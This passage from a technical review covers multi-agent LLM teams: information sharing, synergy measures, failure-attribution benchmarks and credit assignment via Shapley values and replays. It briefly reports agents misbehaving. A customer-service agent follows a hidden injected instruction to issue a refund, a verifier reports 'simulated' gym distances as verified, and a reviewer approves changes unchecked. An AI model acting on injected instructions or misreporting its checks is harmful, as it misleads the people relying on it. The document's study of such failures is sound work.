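The agents were better than people at using the full set of facts but worse at bringing them out in discussion. Across a benchmark of 65 tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the information. Larger groups did worse. A structured procedure for sharing information improved the results substantially, which suggests that how the discussion was organised was part of the problem.

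Fifty-seven of the 65 tasks came from an automatic process that kept only tasks on which GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded when given all the facts and nearly always failed when given only one agent's share. The gap of about 50 percentage points therefore applies to situations chosen because the facts that every agent has are misleading. In ordinary work, the facts that everyone has may often support the right answer.

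The results fit one part of the naming game, in which a label spreads because many agents already say it. Every member of a hidden-profile group can repeat a shared fact, but an unshared fact comes up only if the one member who has it mentions it. The experiment does not test whether larger models lead, because all the agents in a group ran the same model. Li and colleagues also found that a model's size did not reliably predict how well its groups performed. But performance here means finding the right answer, and a large model could have great influence over a group that gets it wrong.

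Whoever distributes the information can influence the decision without taking part in it. If the checkout orchestrator gave three reviewers the same favourable summary but told only one about the failed payment test, the release would probably depend on whether that reviewer mentioned it, even though all three had equal votes.

### Redundancy and synergy

The experiments so far ask whose view a group adopts. Another line of research asks whether a group acts as a unit, in the sense that its members' behaviour fits together in a way that no member's behaviour reveals alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose measuring this by how well the members' actions predict an outcome. For two agents, A and B, they divide the information into four parts:

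total information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose two coding agents each write half of a program and each choose one of two data formats at random. The program runs only if the formats match. One agent's format alone gives no information about whether the program will run, but the two formats together determine it, so the agents' choices carry one bit of information about the outcome, all of it synergistic. Now suppose both agents read the same test result, which is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, and each reports whether the program will run. Either report alone is enough to know the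 outcome, so the whole bit is redundant.

Most cases mix redundancy and synergy, and researchers disagree about how to separate them. Suppose a release requires approval from two reviewers, who each independently approve half of all changes. A release then happens a quarter of the time. The two votes together provide 0.811 bits of information about it, and one vote alone provides 0.311 bits. A common definition sets redundancy at the smaller of the amounts that the two agents provide alone, which gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with a stricter definition and get 0.311 bits of synergy. Their definition counts only what someone could learn about the release without learning anything about either individual vote, for example by hearing only whether the votes matched. Since the same rule and votes can give different synergy figures,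 a figure means little unless the researcher says which definition produced it.

### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

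Agents that all reason alike will often fail to make their guesses add up to a target number. If the target is 65 and all ten agents guess 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If they all then guess 7, the total is 70, which is too high. The group can succeed only if some agents guess differently from others, for instance if five guess 6 and five guess 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

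- **Plain:** the agent should guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback still allows.
- **Persona:** the same instruction follows a description of a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Think about others:** the agent also has a persona and should, as a secondary approach, consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them.

Riedl recorded how far each guess was above or below an equal share of the target. One test then asked whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the separate guesses did:

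score = I(group's error now; its next error) − Σ I(one agent's guess now; the group's next error)

I is the amount of information that the first quantity gives about the second, and the sum covers all ten agents. A positive score indicates synergy. A negative score is inconclusive, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times. A second test checked for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

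The first test was positive for all three prompts when Riedl pooled the groups. However, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. Small effects in the same direction across many groups can produce a significant pooled result, but the test could not reliably identify synergy in a particular group. The other two tests distinguished more clearly between the prompts.

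| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Whether three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No (p = 0.974) |
| Persona | 44% | No (p = 0.846) |
| Think about others | 18% | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The prompt to think about others made groups more predictable but produced the fewest groups with significant pair synergy. Under that prompt, three agents together gave no more information than the best pair. Riedl interprets these results as agents aligning with the shared feedback while settling into different roles, such as regularly guessing high or low.

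The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Riedl therefore tested whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed. Neither did by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). In a regression of this kind, one more unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by e⁰·²⁴, or about 1.27. The interaction makes sense because a group in this game needs its members to pursue the same total but contribute different amounts to it.

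Groups that succeed stop playing, so unsuccessful groups have longer to develop coordination. To avoid counting that extra time, Riedl calculated the synergy and redundancy in this regression from the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups had finished by then, so Riedl gave more weight to the remaining groups whose targets were similarly difficult.

The robustness checks give stronger evidence that synergy exists than that any particular prompt creates it. Riedl first divided guesses into two categories, high and low, and then tried three. After Riedl adjusted for steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups still showed pair synergy, but the groups that thought about others did not (p = 0.991). Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that search for the number mechanically and ignore one another. Only the groups that thought about others passed this stricter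 test (p = 0.025). They were also the only groups to pass the whole-group test using just the first ten rounds (p = 0.028).

Results varied across four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51 to 75 per cent of games, depending on the model and prompt, and showed synergy on most tests. Groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14 per cent and mostly swung between guessing too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

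The evidence that coordination improves results is weaker. Riedl estimated how much prompting agents to think about others raised success by increasing synergy, and the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The evidence for an interaction between synergy and redundancy comes from a single task designed to reward complementary behaviour, so the interaction may not hold for agents that can talk to one another or check their work.

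### Why synergy does not show who decides

Synergy shows that members' actions are informative together, but not that those actions caused the outcome. In the earlier example of two coding agents whose program runs only if their formats match, the orchestrator could assign the formats after deciding whether to submit the program. It could pick the first agent's format at random, then give the second agent the same format if it will submit and the other format if it won't. Neither format alone would predict the submission, but both together would predict it perfectly. The formats would carry one bit of synergy about the submission, just as they did about whether the program would run, even though the agents did not influence the decision to submit.

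Riedl and Rosas warn against inferring causes from synergy. They recommend randomly changing something, such as a prompt or a group member, and observing whether the synergy changes. Riedl assigned the three prompts at random, so the differences between conditions are good evidence that the prompts affected how the groups coordinated, but not that any particular agent led a group.

Even when the members' choices cause the outcome, synergy is a property of the combined choices and cannot be attributed to any one member. When the two coding agents choose their own formats, either could have changed whether the program ran by choosing differently, and the measure gives no reason to credit one more than the other. Redundancy similarly does not show who influenced whom. If two reviewers always vote the same way, their votes are fully redundant whether the first copies the second, the second copies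 the first, or both follow the orchestrator's summary.

To measure one agent's influence in the guessing game, a researcher would have to vary that agent's guesses and let the other nine respond. Adding 5 to any agent's guess raises the total by 5, so all ten agents have the same direct effect in that round. An agent could influence the others only by changing the feedback from "too low" to "too high" or the reverse, and that would depend on how close the total was to the target.

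## Tracing a failure to one agent from the record

When a team fails, its owner usually has only the trace of that run. Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The field is young. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) found no earlier survey that treated it systematically.

Most methods look for the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed.

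### One failure and three possible culprits

Suppose the manager asks the checkout team to take 10 per cent off orders over £50, not counting delivery. The trace has four steps:

| Step | Member | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Tells the coding program to take 10 per cent off orders over £50, "as in the spring sale" |
| 2 | Coding program | Counts delivery towards the £50, although the code for the spring sale left it out |
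| 3 | Orchestrator | Submits the change along with the manager's request |
| 4 | Model reviewer | Approves the change without comparing it with the request, and the change goes live |

A customer who spends £46 on goods and £5 on delivery now gets a discount by mistake. All three agents contributed, and reasonable rules blame different ones:

- **The earliest correction that would have saved the run** points to the orchestrator, because the manager's exact words would probably have led to correct code.
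- **The most serious mistake** is arguably the coding program's, because it could have looked up the spring sale.
- **The last chance to prevent the failure** belonged to the model reviewer, which had the manager's request and could have refused the change.

A company that wanted to improve its instructions would start with the orchestrator, while a company deciding whether a model should approve releases would care more about the reviewer.

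Even the decisive error is uncertain here, because it depends on what the other agents would have done after the correction. If the coding program would have counted delivery anyway, a clearer instruction would not have helped, and the decisive error is at step 2. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem by also correcting the later actions. Taken literally, however, that makes almost any early mistake decisive. Suppose the orchestrator had first misspelled a file name, and the coding program had noticed and opened the right file. Correcting the spelling and everything after it would produce a successful run, so the harmless misspelling would count as the decisive error.

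*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler failure. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and a second agent compared two rankings. The second agent overlooked a film in the table, so it counted five films on both lists when there were six. The table was correct and the final step only repeated the count, so the second agent is the natural one to hold responsible.

### The Who&When benchmark

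Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs come from 127 systems, but a single program, CaptainAgent, assembled 126 of these teams for particular questions, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team with an orchestrator. It supplied 58 of the runs, which have up to 130 steps.

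Three experts divided the logs between them. For each log, they named the agent and step responsible for the failure and gave a reason. They marked the answers they were unsure of, which made up 15 to 30 per cent of each expert's answers. They discussed these until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

The experts' guidelines differ from the formal definition. Under the guidelines, the experts had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then pick one of that agent's steps. On the discount trace, an expert following the guidelines could blame the coding program, while the orchestrator would be at fault under the formal definition. The experts had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

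Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways:

- **Whole log:** the model reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

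The table averages their results over the two kinds of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log gave the best accuracy for the agent, 53.5 per cent, because it helped the model compare agents, but it found the step less often than a random guess would. Reading step by step gave the best accuracy for the step, 14.2 per cent, but was worse at identifying the agent because the model must judge each action before seeing its consequences. In the discount trace, for example, "as in the spring sale" looks harmless until the coding program gets it wrong. All three methods had step accuracy close to zero on the longest logs.

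The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. A company could therefore use these attributions to decide which agent to improve first, even though they are too unreliable to settle any single case.

### Dependencies and imagined corrections

An agent may make several small mistakes that other agents repair, and a model reading the log can easily pick one of those as the cause of the failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *DCFA* by examining how each mistake affected later steps. Their method has a global stage and a local stage.

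In the global stage, a language model lists every step that looks wrong and gives a reason for each. It then builds a dependency graph, drawing an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. Finally, it uses the graph, the log and the correct answer to propose a decisive error.

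The local stage checks that proposal. A model writes a corrected version of each step and predicts how the run would have ended if only the first i steps had been corrected. The method scores the similarity between the predicted result and the correct one, S(i), and calculates what each correction adds:

gain from step i = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The method starts from the proposed error and follows the arrows forwards and backwards. It moves each time to the neighbouring step with the largest gain and stops when no neighbour has a positive gain. A model then chooses the decisive error from the steps the method has collected.

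Suppose the similarity for the discount trace is 0.40 with no corrections, 0.45 with a clear instruction, and 0.95 when the code is corrected too. The instruction adds 0.05 and the code adds 0.50, so the local stage favours the coding program as the source of the failure. This result follows partly from the design, because correcting only the instruction leaves the faulty code in place, even though a clear instruction might have changed the code. The check therefore seems likely to underrate mistakes that cause failures by misleading another agent.

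Wang, Wang and colleagues also broaden the definition of a decisive error. If no single correction would make a run succeed, they count the error whose correction would help most as decisive. In one Magentic-One run, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, the orchestrator passed them on, and a third agent made up an answer. DCFA attributed the failure to the third agent because correcting either earlier step would have reduced the problem without solving it.

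Averaged over six models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8 per cent of CaptainAgent's runs and 20.7 per cent of Magentic-One's. ECHO, the best earlier method compared, found it in 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. The headline improvement of 8.27 percentage points is the average of the two gains, 12.5 and 4.0. Most of the improvement came from the global stage. The local stage added 1.9 points on CaptainAgent's runs and 3.5 on Magentic-One's, and increased the time per log from about 32 seconds to 300.

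### The best current scores

In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods under common conditions, and DCFA did less well than ECHO. DCFA found the right step in 37.5 per cent of Who&When runs with one model and 36.4 per cent with another, while ECHO found it in 40.2 and 44.0 per cent. DCFA's own tests used different models, so the advantage it showed there may depend on the model.

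CoLFA, a method for tracing failures, starts from the final result and works backwards. It follows handoffs between agents and looks for numbers, names or quotations that recur in different steps. A model then reads the steps this identifies in detail and an outline of the rest. With one of the models, CoLFA used about 7,000 tokens per log, compared with 107,000 for DCFA.

DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, also builds a graph of which steps used earlier instructions or results. It traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects before choosing one. The table gives results for all 184 Who&When runs.

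| Method | Model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Qwen3.8-Max | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Whole log, rerun by Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |

Much of the progress in naming the agent seems to come from better models, since the whole-log method now scores 65.8 per cent. New methods matter more for finding the step, where CoLFA raised accuracy from 28.3 to 46.2 per cent with the same Claude model.

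DeFA has the highest figures here, but Deng and colleagues did not compare it with CoLFA. Both papers tested a method called DeepDebug, though with different models. DeFA's step accuracy was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than DeepDebug's, and CoLFA's was 7 to 13 points higher, so DeFA's lead over CoLFA may be small. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, based on comparisons with a different set of methods.

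Failures are still difficult to locate in long traces. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6 per cent of cases and came within five steps of it in 36.2 per cent.

### When failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the earliest step after which no feasible continuation of the run would succeed. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it.

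This rule assigns the failure in the discount trace to the model reviewer, because the faulty code did not make failure inevitable while the reviewer could still refuse it. If the retailer had no reviewers and let the orchestrator release changes alone, the rule would assign the failure to the orchestrator for submitting the code at step 3. Adding a reviewer therefore moves the blame away from the agents that made the mistake. For questions of authority, the rule helps identify who last had the power to stop a failure, while the decisive error is better for finding where the failure began.

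The annotators evidently did not take "inevitable" literally, since most of the steps they blamed in two of the three systems they studied came early in the run. A literal reading would place the blame near the end, because a language model could always notice a mistake at the next step.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so the labels for its runs name parts of its software, such as its planning component, rather than members of a team.

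TraceElephant also records the instructions and messages each agent received, the tools it had and the design of the system, whereas Who&When mostly contains what agents produced. This extra information could change who is to blame for the discount, because outputs alone would not show whether the model reviewer had received the manager's request. If the reviewer had not received it, it could not have known that delivery should not count. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

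They measured the value of the additional information by withholding it from GPT-4o, which searched each trace for the culprit.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Before rounding, the figures for the full record are 65.9 and 30.3 per cent. The full record improved step accuracy by about 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76 per cent. Rerunning a few steps after a correction raised step accuracy further, to 33.3 per cent. These scores are lower than DeFA's on Who&When, but GPT-4o is a much older model and the labels follow a different definition.

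In Magentic-One's runs, the model found the right step in 52 per cent of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it was in the first third. This system's failures usually begin early, where the method was least accurate.

### Types of failure

Another approach is to classify what went wrong. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, sorts failures into problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. The discount trace has all three. The coding program did not follow the specification, it did not ask what "as in the spring sale" meant, and the reviewer failed to verify the result.

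In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When, and assign MAST labels. Each run received 2.9 labels on average. The table includes only types that appeared in at least five runs, and its shares are calculated from those counts.

| Category | Types of failure (number of runs) | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
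| Specification | Disobeying the task specification (49), repeating steps (33), disobeying a role (7), not knowing when to stop (5) | 34% |
| Misalignment between agents | Actions that do not match the reasoning (43), drifting from the task (15), not asking for clarification (12) | 26% |
| Verification | Missing or incomplete checks (44), incorrect checks (44), stopping too early (22) | 40% |

These shares describe a sample dominated by two systems, and no person checked the labels. They may differ considerably for other teams.

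A MAST label does not identify the agent that caused a failure. Of the 44 runs with an incorrect check, 16 began with a wrong decision and 16 with a made-up fact. The rest began with a corrupted handoff, a misread observation or a defective brief. The checker failed in all 44 runs, but fixing the original problem would have required changing different parts of the team in different runs.

### Whether one agent and one step are to blame

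Naming a single agent seems too simple for many of these runs, because several agents often had a chance to prevent the same failure. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

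In 34 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. If either fault alone was enough to make a run fail, correcting only one would not have saved it, so the run has no decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can handle such cases because it lets an analyst suppose that one fault was absent before testing the other.

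Sometimes the final answer did not come from an agent. In 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced the final answer. Who&When attributes four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents. Those agents may have made real mistakes, but correcting them might not have prevented the crash. This evidence is stronger than the rest of the study because it comes from a text search of the logs rather than Claude's judgment.

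### Whether annotators agree

Annotators agree moderately well on which agent and which step caused a failure. Before any discussion, Chen, Wang and colleagues' three annotators scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. The final labels in both benchmarks are unanimous because the annotators discussed their differences until they agreed, so a new group might settle the hard cases differently.

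Wang, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to read the 88 Who&When runs and find the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose effects reached the end of the run. The origin matched the human label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Often, a plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that the experts had labelled merely acted on it. An earlier origin does not show that the human label was wrong, because the two definitions differ. However, a method could correctly trace a failure to its source and still score lower on Who&When.

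### Whether the imagined correction would have worked

Who&When's experts judged from the logs whether a correction would have saved each run, and DCFA relies on a model's prediction, but neither tested the correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt such judgments, since many failures come from the design of the system and even a good correction may not rescue the whole run. For example, a coding program that often misreads vague instructions might misread the next one too, even if one misreading were corrected.

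A benchmark can avoid this problem by starting with successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures. For each one, its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused the failure.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 80.3 per cent of 300 Who&When Pro runs, compared with 52.7 per cent on Who&When. The whole-log method's score rose even more, from 17.9 to 69.7 per cent. Labels from a known cause may be more consistent than expert opinion, making high scores easier to reach. An inserted error may also be easier to spot than one that develops through several agents' misunderstandings. These results therefore do not show that a method could trace four in five ordinary failures.

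### Why these methods leave out successes

A decisive error is defined only for runs that failed, so the benchmarks contain only failed runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 380 runs and discarded the 160 that did not fail. If the model reviewer had noticed the delivery charge and refused the change, it would have protected the company from the mistake, but no method in this section would have credited it for doing so.

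Running the existing methods on successful traces would not solve this. In their whole-log method, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to name one agent even if none has made an obvious mistake, so it would probably blame an agent in a successful trace too.

The definition also works poorly in reverse, when an analyst looks for the earliest action whose replacement would have turned success into failure. A sufficiently bad replacement would ruin the run at almost any step, so to get a useful answer the analyst would have to specify what the agent might realistically have done instead. In a failed run, the natural replacement is the correct action, but a successful run has no equivalent.

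Harmless choices are even harder to trace, because they don't change whether the run succeeds. If the orchestrator chooses between two equally good page layouts, it decides what customers see, but there is no error to find. A failure study could therefore miss an agent that makes most of a team's decisions and makes them well.

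## Crediting agents by removing them or replaying a run

Failure attribution works only on runs that failed. Experiments can credit agents in any run, by changing the team and comparing the results. One way is to remove an agent and run the task without it. Another is to return to a recorded step, change what one agent did there, and let the rest of the team continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the second comparison as:

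credit of a step = U(original run) − U(run with that step deleted or replaced)

Here U is the score of a run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Two agents that can replace each other

Leave-one-out credit is the team's score minus its score without one agent. Suppose the retailer gives each fix to two coding programs, A and B, and has a testing program check the code. The company tries every combination and records how often the changes work:

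| Agents taking part | Changes that work |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A alone | 60% |
| B alone | 60% |
| Tester alone | 0% |
| A and B | 60% |
| A and tester | 90% |
| B and tester | 90% |
| All three | 90% |

Coding programs A and B fail on the same fixes, so having both is no better than having one. Removing A leaves the team's success rate at 90 per cent, so A's leave-one-out credit is zero, and so is B's. The tester's credit is 30 points. A company that kept only agents with positive credit would drop both A and B, leaving no agent to write the fixes.

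The Shapley value instead averages what an agent adds across every order in which the agents could join. A adds 60 points in the two orders where it joins first and 90 in the order tester, A, B. It adds nothing in the other three, because B has already joined. A's average is 210 ÷ 6, or 35 points.

| Agent | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 35 |
| B | 0 | 35 |
| Tester | 30 | 20 |
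| Total | 30 | 90 |

Leave-one-out credit correctly predicts what would happen if the company dropped one agent from the current team but, unlike Shapley credit, doesn't divide the team's success among its members.

### The cost of testing every subset

The number of subsets doubles with each added agent, from eight for three agents to 1,024 for ten. Language models' outputs vary, so each subset needs repeated runs. With 100 runs per subset, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten agents would then need 102,400 runs. Leave-one-out credit would need only 1,100, because it tests just the full team and the ten teams of nine.

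Researchers can estimate Shapley credit with fewer runs by sampling the orders in which agents are added. Adding ten agents one at a time takes ten runs, so 100 random orders take 1,000 runs. Each agent's credit then has a standard error of at most 10 points. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) samples orders this way to credit the steps of a single agent's run. Shah reruns a subset each time it comes up, because reusing the earlier result would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

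### Why removing an orchestrator is a poor test of its decisions

If the company removed the orchestrator from the checkout team, the coding program would receive no instructions. The experimenter could pass on the manager's request directly, but the coding program would then also have to plan the work. Either way, the remaining agents would face a different task. Comparing the team's results with and without the orchestrator therefore measures the value of having one, not the quality of its decisions. An orchestrator that gave poor instructions could still earn high credit if the team could do nothing without it.

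Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Trace Is the State*, that deleting a message changes the inputs a later agent would normally receive if that agent reads the message. The resulting error in the credit depends on how far the inputs shift and how much the score depends on them, and extra runs do not reduce it. The error is zero if no agent reads the message. At any one step, the error changes the credit of every possible message by the same amount, so it does not affect which message looks best. But the amount differs between steps, which makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

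Some training methods credit agents by removing them. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train one agent to think about a problem and another to solve it, and credit each by comparing the pair's result with the result without that agent. This often improved the pair's results in mathematics, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Evidently, a crude credit signal can still be useful for training.

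### Changing one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues' own method, C3, keeps the agent and varies what it writes:

1. Record a run, including everything each agent reads.
2. Return to one step and have the same agent write several alternative messages.
3. Continue the run several times from each alternative.
4. Credit each alternative with its average score minus the average score of the others.

Suppose the orchestrator writes four versions of its instruction about the discount, and the team continues four times from each. The versions lead to success in four, three, three and two runs. The first version's credit is its success rate of 100 per cent minus the average of the other three (75, 75 and 50 per cent), or about 33 percentage points. Everything before the instruction was the same, so only the instruction or chance can explain the difference.

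Chance is a serious problem with so few runs, however. For n alternatives that share B continuations equally, the variance of the credit is:

variance = σ² × n² ÷ [B × (n − 1)]

Here σ² is the variance of the score when the message stays the same. It is 0.25 for a success rate of 50 per cent, so four alternatives and 16 continuations give a standard error of about 29 points. A standard error of 5 points would take about 530 continuations. A credit of 33 points from 16 runs is therefore weak evidence about one decision. Such estimates can still guide training, because training uses many of them.

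In a two-agent team solving mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternatives using four continuations of each. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 new continuations of each. The correlation between two such 16-continuation rankings was only 0.73. A model that Chen, Sun and colleagues trained to predict the scores without rerunning anything reached a correlation of 0.29.

They also checked whether the opening agent's messages ranked similarly in two halves of the same data. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents but 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the longer chain's score. An agent that acts first may therefore have little effect on the result.

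A replay is exact only if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memory and decisions about who acts next. The experimenter can resample random elements, but this adds noise. Runs on a live website are harder to replay, because restoring the agents' messages does not restore stock levels or undo customers' orders. The retailer would have to replay releases on a test copy of the site, which might behave differently.

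### Redoing an early step also redoes the later ones

Shah describes a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. To find the step that caused the improper refund, Shah has the model make each choice again, continues the run many times and compares the failure rate with the original run.

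But redoing an early step also makes the agent choose again at every later step. Redoing the harmless order lookup may prevent the refund only because the agent happens to decide differently afterward. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still reduces the failure rate by a statistically significant amount. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, because issuing the money only carries out that decision. C3 largely avoids this problem because it generates a new continuation for every alternative it compares.

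For the faulty discount, Shah's rule would assign blame to the model reviewer if the reviewer sometimes rejected the change when its step was rerun. If the reviewer approved the change every time, rerunning its step would make no difference, so the rule would move back to the coding program and a consistently careless reviewer would escape blame.

Shah also tested an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either would prevent the failure, so crediting steps one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Sampled Shapley values gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. The calculation works on artificial cases, where the right answer is known, but these results don't establish how well it would work for a real team. Models that companies run on shared servers may respond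 differently to identical inputs, so Shah reports how often a replay reproduces the original action.

### How SHARP credits a planner

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and the workers to which it assigns subtasks. One model plays every role, with different prompts. Each agent's reward has three parts:

reward = α × team result + β × agent's credit + γ × tool score

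The team result is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the tool score reflects whether the agent's tool calls were valid. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. The credits are:

worker's credit = team result − team result with that worker masked out

planner's credit = λ × average of max(worker's credit, 0) over all workers

SHARP describes its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but its formula for a worker's credit is a single leave-one-out comparison. If two workers find the same essential fact, each may get zero credit.

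SHARP sets the planner's credit at a fixed multiple, λ, of the workers' average positive credit, without removing the planner or replaying any of its decisions. Suppose a team of four workers succeeds and only one was essential. That worker's credit is 1, the others' are 0, and the planner's is λ ÷ 4. If the planner had also given the essential subtask to a second worker as a precaution, and both had completed it, the planner and all the workers would get 0 credit.

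In a failed run the team result is 0, so no worker's credit can be positive. The planner's credit is then 0 whether its plan was good or bad. The formula may encourage planners to use workers that affect the result, but the credit it assigns is not evidence of what the planner caused.

With the Qwen3-8B model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, and the best alternative, MATPO, averaged 30.81. MATPO also trains a planner and workers but rewards them only for the shared result. SHARP's additional rewards seem to help somewhat with training, though this comparison does not test whether each agent's credit is right.

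### Reading contribution from a single run

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to calculate Shapley credit without rerunning the team. They define an agent's contribution by the information it produced, passed on or transformed in support of the parts of an answer that earn points.

Their method starts from a scoring guide. A language model traces each statement that earned points back through the run and notes which agents produced the earlier statements it relied on. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose work was enough to support the statement, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the statement's points among those agents. These groups resemble the minimal sufficient coalitions of an AuthorityLens audit, but they leave out agents that could have supplied support but didn't in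 that run.

In one of their examples, a diagnosis earns 10 points and a prescription earns 20. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms. Agent B uses them to infer the diagnosis and work out that the dose should be halved. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the medical record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis can therefore come from A and B together or from C alone, while the prescription requires A, B and D.

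| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Prescription | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

For the diagnosis alone, leave-one-out credit would be zero for every agent, because the statement has support whichever one is missing.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each question. They calculated the reference Shapley values by scoring every subset of agents. Kendall's correlation in the table is 1 when a method ranks the agents in the same order as the reference.

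| Method | Kendall's correlation | Total error in points | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every subset | 1 (the reference) | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
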